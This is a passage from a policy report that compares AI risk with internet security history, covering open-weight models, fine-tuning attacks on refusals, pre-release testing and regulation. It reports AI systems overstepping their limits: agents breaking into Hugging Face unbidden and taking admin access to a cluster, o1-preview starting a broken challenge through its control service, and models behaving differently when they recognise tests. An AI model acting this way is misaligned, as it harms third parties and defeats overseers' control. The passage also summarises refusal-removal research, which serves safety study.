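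The later investigation gave outsiders an unusually close look, within limits that OpenAI set. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and received over a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it chose the period they studied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that this period was narrow and left out the missed warnings of May and OpenAI's own response. Wijk and colleagues say they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

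METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigations would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

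## Open model weights: releases that cannot be patched or recalled

OpenAI could pause and retrain its long-running model in 2026 because it held every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release and survive whatever changes people make after downloading them.

### Software updates and published weights

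Ordinary software has a version of this problem too, since many home routers and medical devices run code that nobody plans to update. The difference between software and open weights is therefore partly one of degree.

| What people are using | What the developer can do about a flaw | What has to happen before the fix works |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | Change the only copy | Nothing more |
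| Supported software | Send out a patch, sometimes automatically | Owners install it |
| Abandoned device | Usually nothing, because nobody writes patches for it | Owners replace or disconnect it |
| Open-weight model | Publish a better model | Everyone gives up the old one, including people who misuse it |

A PHP patch protects a website's owner, whereas a refusal trained into an open-weight model restrains the person running the model. The refusal is more like copy protection on a film, because the person it is meant to stop has the whole file and unlimited time to try to remove it.

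Companies that run open models for other people have some control over how those models are used. A model with two trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) takes up about two terabytes at one byte each. That is far more than a home computer's memory, so many people use the largest open models through these companies. A host can filter requests or stop offering an old model, much as WordPress.com protected its customers from the PHP flaws. But a criminal can choose another host or rent machines, and smaller models run on personal computers.

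### How long trained refusals last

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Anyone with the weights can continue the training with different examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, so a little more training can bring back an ability that seemed to be gone.

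In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily tampering removes a model's refusals. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each model, they searched for the settings that did the most damage to its safeguards. They excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost its general abilities is of little use to a criminal.

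The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means specific and convincing help. Under the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were just as easy to tamper with in a smaller trial. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, weakened refusals. The scores measure how readily a tampered model gives harmful help and how convincing that help is, but not whether it would work. Models this small may also contain little really dangerous knowledge.

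Hardening helped little. The best of the five hardened models was TAR, whose developers had trained it against simulated tampering. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. Even before tampering, TAR scored about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version, partly because it ignored the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also themselves hardened three models with seven defenses. No defense resisted the whole range of tampering while leaving the model as capable as before.

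The defenses did better against weak attacks. After the researchers adjusted one defense, it cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the retraining was brief and used little harmful material. Such defenses may still keep a company from removing a model's refusals by accident, or stop someone who gives up early.

Published claims for these defenses have often not held up. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights). Outside testers found that the best defenses lasted only several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-test of TAR and of RepNoise, a defense that tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. Changes as minor as using different random numbers during training overturned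 the original conclusions.

Zloczower and colleagues then tried the simplest attack they could think of, training for longer. They put six defenses on four models and retrained each combination at three speeds, for 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the fastest speed, all six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's. But one defense kept one model's score low throughout, and some models became harmful only by losing general ability.

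They explain that the developer designs the defense once, before release, and has to guess how long an attacker will train. The attacker can examine the finished model and train for longer than the developer guessed. The government's C2 grade for operating systems had a similar weakness, because a product could pass the fixed test and still be broken by attackers who tried something else.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

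O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. A simple program first searched every document for terms on a list and flagged fewer than 10 percent. The stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents. A milder one sent the flagged documents in the final stage of training to a small language model, which deleted about half of them. The milder filter's checks used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

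The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests can overstate what a model has learned, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version that doesn't show the model the choices. On the harder version the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

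The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the usual defenses. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defense that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

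These are the best results described here for any open-weight safeguard, but they come from the people who built it. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusal-based defenses, so their work doesn't show how filtering would do in an independent re-test. The attack was also small. It used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues had trained each model, and a wealthy attacker could use far more.

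The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well on 1,000 questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already look up the text gains less from the model. They also tried training models on false information about biological threats, which often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

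Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. Much of the knowledge about pathogens is in documents that a developer can find and leave out. But hacking ability mostly comes with general programming skill. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) observes that it emerged in Anthropic's Mythos when developers trained models to be software engineers. A developer could hardly remove hacking ability without making the model worse at writing software.

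For biology, though, filtering is a good argument for putting safeguards first. It took little compute because O'Brien and colleagues did it before training, and the methods for removing knowledge from a finished model are much weaker.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that can't make refusals last can still assess how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether someone could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. High is the level below Critical in the company's Preparedness Framework. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

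*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. Both were less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below OpenAI's High capability level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology, but on most tests at least one of them already did about as well. An internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and OpenAI released it.

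This is a better test than checking whether a model refuses, because it assumes the refusals will fail. But it measures what OpenAI's researchers could do with 2025 training methods, and people can retrain the same file with better methods for as long as copies exist. A mistake would do serious harm, as in the economic models' example of a release that nobody can withdraw.

The comparison with other open models can also drift, because it tests marginal risk and each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model 5 percent better than the last. No single release advances the frontier much, but the tenth model is over 60 percent better than the starting model.

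### Reading code and reading weights

Zuckerberg's comparison of open models with Linux depends partly on what people can do with what they download. Linux comes with its source code, which programmers wrote for other programmers to read. Someone reading fingerd's source code in 1988 could have noticed the missing length check, added it and known that the hole was closed. Berkeley could then have put the change into the version that everyone copied.

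Weights are billions of numbers set by training. No single number holds a rule such as "refuse this request", so a person learns almost nothing by reading the file. A developer can also publish the weights without the training data.

People instead study an open model by running it, recording its internal activity and retraining it to see what changes. Hossain and colleagues cite one finding from such work, that refusals depend largely on a single feature of a model's internal activity. People have used this finding to remove refusals, but it hasn't produced a lasting repair. Nobody can confirm that a flaw is gone by reading a retrained model, the way people could by reading the length check. Maintainers also can't combine two people's separate improvements to a model as easily as they combine edits to code.

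Open source code doesn't guarantee repairs either. Anyone could read PHP's code, yet its two serious flaws went unrepaired for more than a decade.

A model released with its training data is closer to Linux. O'Brien and colleagues published their data, filters and models, so others can check what was left out of training. But few organizations could afford to retrain a large model from these materials.

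The comparison works better for adoption. Companies can adapt Linux and run it on their own machines, and open models are spreading for similar reasons. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives. In August, 60 percent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

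OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so they probably use open ones more than most people do. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, so the true share could be higher or lower. But Linux stays secure because its users get repairs that programmers can check, not because it is popular, and open weights offer nothing equivalent.

### What open weights give defenders, researchers and the public

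Supporters of open weights can point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to investigate the attack with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Brian Williamson, a consultant, describes the case in an article for the think tank CEPA. He thinks safeguards can leave defenders worse off, because capable attackers will get strong models anyway. He cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who observes that attacking a network and defending it begin with the same steps. A filter that checks only the request therefore can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker.

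Williamson also credits GLM-5.2 with defusing the danger, although by his own account its job was to investigate the attack. The episode shows that refusals can hurt victims, but open weights aren't the only remedy. A victim who had already joined Project Glasswing or OpenAI's program for testers might have met no refusal. However, the developer decides who may join, and a company has to join before it needs help. Hugging Face could use an open model without asking anyone, but it had the machines and the skill to run one, which many victims would lack.

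Open weights also help research. Hossain, Zloczower and their colleagues could expose weak defenses only because they were free to retrain the models. By contrast, the investigators who studied OpenAI's agents had to work within limits the company set.

The argument about concentrated power is harder to measure, but a recent case illustrates it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. People running a downloaded model could have kept using it, because neither a developer nor a government can withdraw weights once they are public, whether the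 model is dangerous or useful.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that American security agencies will gradually take control of who may use the best AI, partly through secret rules. He would accept much more misuse in return for wider access. Even so, he thinks supporters of open models can't win by repeating old arguments about open software, because officials will keep asking whether anyone could train the guardrails out. He suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones in a way that is hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues attempted this for biology.

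### How long a delay protects

Holding back a powerful model protects people only until someone releases an open one that is about as good. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues give a lag of 6 to 12 months.

A recent case is at the short end of these ranges. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has reached the level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. By his account, GLM-5.3's weights were public by about early September, so the lag was at most about five months. This is one writer's judgment about one kind of ability, but a test by Epoch AI gives it some support. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer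 of a Firefox user who visited it.

Five months is enough time to write many repairs, including the one for PHP, but organizations take about eight months on average to patch a vulnerability, according to Healey. A five-month lag therefore protects organizations that patch quickly, while many others would still be exposed when attackers get an open model that nobody can withdraw.

In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought defenders might have needed only a few weeks' head start after Mythos. That looks too hopeful after the PHP emergency. They expect biological threats to be harder to defend against, because developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer than patching software.

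It is unclear how much harm open weights have already done. Lambert, who has long argued for open models, wrote in the weeks before the emergency that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. At the end of October he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, but he largely stood by his view and expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse. The economist Noah Smith is more alarmed, and on his blog, Noahpinion (2026), he blames open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, for enabling people with no skill to hack.

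The October cases are good evidence that AI helps attackers, but they show little about how much of that help came from open weights. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies and a hacker who used an AI tool against hundreds of organizations, but gives no details of the models involved.

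The lag depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its weights, so a single developer can't lengthen it by withholding its own. Leicht notes that the leading open models are now Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would probably do little to slow attackers. It could also make American companies more dependent on Chinese models.

### Rules for open weights in late 2026

US rules have so far been stricter for hosted models than for open ones, although a hosted model is much easier to withdraw. An executive order in June allowed the government to examine some models during the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies how it would test these models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) (roughly, "White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), which relays American press reports, says the tests cover only closed American models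 with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers submit them voluntarily. People familiar with the plan said the government might add open models later if their abilities improved sharply. Excluding open models is reasonable while they are well behind closed ones, but a lag of five months leaves little time to change the policy.

The government would also need a different kind of test for open models. Leicht recounts that officials accepted the release of Fable 5 after Anthropic showed them how its classifiers, programs that screen requests, would stop dangerous ones. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the classifiers out. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that officials without a suitable test will ban powerful open models. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, to develop tests that assume built-in safeguards will fail.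 OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is one example.

In Washington, the debate over open weights is now largely about China. According to Uren, the House report recommends that the United States build up its own open models. He agrees, but finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese ones. DoorDash, a delivery company consulted for the report, said it already treats all model output as untrusted. David C advises companies to handle prompt injection the same way.

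The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it has not restricted the models themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It has not given open models special priority either. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that they are missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

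China may restrict exports of its strongest model weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules whose thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 computing operations, and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant rankings. Foreign customers could still use some Chinese AI services through websites and APIs. The American tests, by contrast, cover hosted models but not weights. China probably wants to keep valuable technology at home more than to prevent misuse. The public consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules keep these thresholds, fewer open models near the frontier may appear and the lag may grow, regardless of US policy. Models that Chinese companies have already published would stay in circulation.

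## Where the comparison holds and where AI's risks differ

Both sides of the debate base their arguments on a comparison between AI and the internet, and each tends to list the similarities that help its case. Philosophers who study analogies judge such arguments more strictly, and by their standard the two sides rely on different parts of the internet's history.

### What makes an analogy strong

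In an argument from analogy, someone notes that two things are alike in some ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. Counting the likenesses is a bad way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a famous example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and thought they might well have living creatures too. These likenesses are real, but they are not enough to produce life.

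The philosopher Paul Bartha (2009) proposes a better test in *By Parallel Reasoning*. The arguer must explain how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the familiar case, for example by causing it. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. Even an analogy that passes is fairly weak evidence. As Kenny Easwaran notes in a review of the book, people typically use analogies in subjects they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

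AI shares most of the causes of the internet's lasting insecurity, but it is much less certain to share the conditions that made that insecurity bearable. Supporters of safeguards-first predict that AI released without protections will stay insecure for decades. The internet did so because vendors gained by releasing early, much of the damage fell on other people, shared protocols were expensive to change, and skilled attackers exploited the weaknesses. Supporters of deploy-first predict that people can repair AI while they use it and gain far more than they lose. This approach worked on the internet, to the extent it did, because engineers could find and fix flaws, harm mostly came after release, and no failure was too large to recover from.

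| Feature | The internet | AI | Side favored for hosted models | Side favored for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for speed | Early vendors won markets | Developers compete to release first | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| Who bears the harm | Often third parties | Often third parties | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| Lock-in | Many independent owners had to change | Strong for agent protocols and published weights, weak for hosted models | Deploy-first | Safeguards-first |
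| Adversaries | Criminals and governments | The same, with AI to help them | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| Fixing a flaw | Possible in code, though repairs spread slowly | No reliable way to remove a flaw from a model | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| When harm can start | Mostly after release | Also during training and testing | Neither | Neither |
| Time to build defenses | Weeks to write many patches, months or years to install them | Similar for hacking, much longer for biology | Deploy-first for hacking, safeguards-first for biology | Safeguards-first |
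| Worst case | Costly but recoverable | Disputed, possibly mass deaths | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| Acting alone | Worms followed fixed instructions | Agents choose their own methods | Safeguards-first | Safeguards-first |
| Who can correct it | Millions of owners | A few companies | Deploy-first | Safeguards-first |

Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies gain from speed, that outsiders bear much of the harm, or that capable attackers exist. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků illustrates the pressure for speed with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He says engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious next to competitors' cars. Companies don't always give in to this pressure, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

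Lock-in is weak only for hosted models, because their developers can replace them and users can often switch to a competitor.

### Finding and fixing a flaw

A programmer could fix fingerd by adding one length check, but a model has no corresponding line of code to correct. Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection with memory errors like fingerd's. In both, an attacker supplies what should be data and the system treats it as a command. Decades of defenses failed to stop attacks on memory errors. Programmers can avoid nearly all of these errors by using a programming language that blocks writes outside the space set aside for the data, but language models have no equivalent protection yet.

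With ordinary software, money can also buy reliability. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program that had about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. Professional code typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. By contrast, researchers wrote about 9,000 papers on slightly altered images that fool image-recognition models without finding a satisfactory lasting defense. Attackers also have an advantage, since a new jailbreak usually takes far less work than a new defense.

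Williams-King and colleagues rely on other people's results and on examples from 2022 to 2024, which limits their evidence. Their comparison of safety training with internet routing also holds only in part. Routing still has gaps largely because many networks haven't adopted a fix that works, whereas safety training leaves gaps even when a developer applies it to every copy of a model.

Williams-King and colleagues also concede that people can sometimes add security to a finished system by building a protected layer on top of it. For AI, the layer would be filters and limits on what a model may do. Supporters of deploy-first can't count on repairing the model itself after release. But a rule that developers must first prove a model cannot be jailbroken would block every current model, so a workable safeguards-first rule would have to require testing the model together with the controls around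 it. In the long run, Williams-King and colleagues would like an AI to supply a mathematical proof that an action is safe, which a simple program could check. They acknowledge that the things people care about most, such as human intentions, are hard to define precisely enough for such a proof.

### Harm before release

The argument over the internet is mostly about release, because a program that nobody runs on a connected machine does no harm to strangers. A powerful AI model can be dangerous earlier, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). While the company is still training or testing the model, thieves can steal its weights, employees can secretly misuse it, and the model can pursue goals nobody intended. The company can end the risk from misuse by switching off access, but the risk of theft continues after training stops, for as long as the weights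 exist and the company's security is weak.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 18 months after METR's warning, which is strong evidence that a model can be dangerous while it is being tested. Williams-King and colleagues describe a milder case from 2024, in which a hacking challenge that OpenAI gave its o1-preview model failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled the challenge, and started the challenge itself. There is less evidence for the danger of employees secretly misusing a model, since METR gives no example of it.

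Because rules about release cannot prevent such harm, METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before employees use a model widely, and it still considers testing before release necessary. It also recommends better forecasts of the next model's abilities, stronger protection for weights, and monitoring inside the company. METR's case for disclosure partly supports OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adjust. People who know that a model can produce realistic fake photographs can be suspicious of photographs, even if the company hasn't released the model.

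Janků, writing before the attack, went further. He wanted governments to decide which systems are too dangerous to build and to demand guarantees before development starts. That would cover the period METR worries about, but regulators would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test yet. Such forecasts are difficult because new abilities often surprise even the developers.

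Tests are also less reliable when a model can recognize them. Williams-King and colleagues point out that security specialists have long had this problem. They run suspicious programs on a simulated computer to observe their behavior, but some malicious programs check for signs of the simulation and do nothing harmful when they find them. AI and ordinary software share this problem, which weakens the case for relying only on tests before release.

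### How long defenses take

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was easy to deal with in some ways, because firms that had it early, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, could use it to find and patch flaws in their own software.

Defenses against biological weapons take longer to build. Governments would need to provide vaccines and protective equipment, get DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and have health agencies watch for new pathogens. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that even then, perfect protection is nearly impossible. They conclude that governments should start building these defenses before the dangerous models exist, because relying only on approvals before release would delay each model for a long time.

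If screening takes two years to set up and a comparable open-weight model appears five months after the first dangerous hosted one (about the gap Lambert's account suggests for hacking), withholding the hosted model would cover only five of the 24 months. For screening to be ready when the open-weight model appears, work on it would have to start 19 months before the first dangerous hosted model was built.

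For hacking, a hosted model released first to defenders can do more good than harm, though people can lose much of the benefit by installing patches slowly, as they did with PHP's. Biology differs from hacking in a way that favors putting safeguards first, but the most important safeguards may be in laboratories and public health agencies, where AI companies have little control.

### The worst case, and systems that act alone

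The internet's worms were expensive, but people cleaned up their machines and carried on. Experts disagree about how much worse AI could be. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, several respond to Amodei's warning that a "swarm" of AI agents could soon take control of the internet. Vishal Misra of Columbia University thinks this is unlikely because the internet runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers and has "no central switch to flip". John Thickstun of Cornell adds that the agents would need enormous computing power, which depends on scarce chips.

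Both points are reasonable but incomplete. Variety among its computers protected much of the network from the Morris worm, but most websites today run on one language, PHP. Agents inside an AI company also start with plenty of computing power. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

A failure could also be terrible without spreading everywhere. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worries less about the whole internet than about an out-of-control AI causing an industrial disaster. He adds that this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI told to collect data might break into websites to get it, because it lacks the common sense to recognize limits the request didn't state.

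AI agents that act on their own pose a partly new problem. The Morris worm also spread without its author's help, but it followed instructions he had written. OpenAI's agents worked out their own way into Hugging Face, and nobody had asked them to. People disagree about how much of this was the agents' own doing. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, published the view that people failed to control the agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses an existing term, "normal accident", for failures that people should expect from any complicated, tightly connected system. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models did from what the systems around them permitted.

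These readings are compatible. Dubach reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. That is fast, but OpenAI still had days to notice and stop the attack. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can do harm without a human attacker and that ordinary monitoring could have limited that harm. Both findings favor putting safeguards first, though inside the company and well before release.

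### A few companies in control

No official could have switched off TCP/IP in 1995, but in June 2026 the US government briefly shut down Mythos with an order to one company. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model that month. Because so few companies run the most capable hosted models, a mistaken release is much easier to reverse. In the economic models, releasing early and learning from use makes the most sense when a release is easy to reverse, and this is the best argument for deploying hosted models first.

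The advantage of being able to withdraw a model ends once an open model catches up, and concentrated control makes officials' mistakes more harmful. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the government shut off Mythos over a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models. They fear that officials will act on whatever comes to their attention and overlook what companies conceal. A company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, and had no duty to report them, might hesitate to tell the government. The power to withdraw a model would be less useful if using it led developers to conceal dangers.

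### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument that AI's harms will resemble those of earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world a great deal, but gradually, because companies need years to build products around it and reorganize their work. They therefore argue that people should prepare mainly through resilience, which they define, following earlier scholars, as a system's capacity to deal with harm.

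They don't expect refusal training to stop misuse, because a request may be harmful only in context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. The useful defenses act after the model has produced its output, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. They would also avoid limiting powerful AI to a few companies. If many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as the Windows worms did in the 2000s.

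Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model with the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether it is above zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until further observation settled the question. They also argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack counts against this argument, because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had given them a job. The asteroid comparison is a good argument for research, but astronomers could observe the asteroid without making it more dangerous, while developers learn about stronger models mostly by building them.

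In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor drew on the internet's history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They write that society defeated worms with better operating systems, patching, and rewards for people who reported flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws automatically became freely available, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. As an example of overreaction, they cite a Senate bill drafted after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

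They concede that attackers briefly had the upper hand when worms first spread, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. Slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganizing a company. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. It may do so over time in cybersecurity. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are sensible measures, but the history of worms is little evidence that society could absorb an epidemic while putting them in place.

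Their main critics reject the premise about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that they looked at cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive users set the pace. The critics cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though hospitals had bought few AI diagnostic systems. The study is good evidence that people adopt AI without waiting for their employers. The critics also expect AI companies to use their own models to build better ones, starting a cycle of rapid improvement within two to ten years. If that forecast is right, people would have much less time to find and repair AI's flaws than they had with the internet.

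Other critics doubt the comparison itself. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. In the LessWrong forum post *AI is not normal technology*, a critic replies that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because strong defenses are even more urgent if the technology is abnormal.

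The two sides probably agree most about building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that they think would help whichever side is right, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who adopt AI. They would cautiously add open model releases, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Schools, hospitals and small government offices are still poorly defended, so the measures that are supposed to make restrictions unnecessary are mostly not in place yet.
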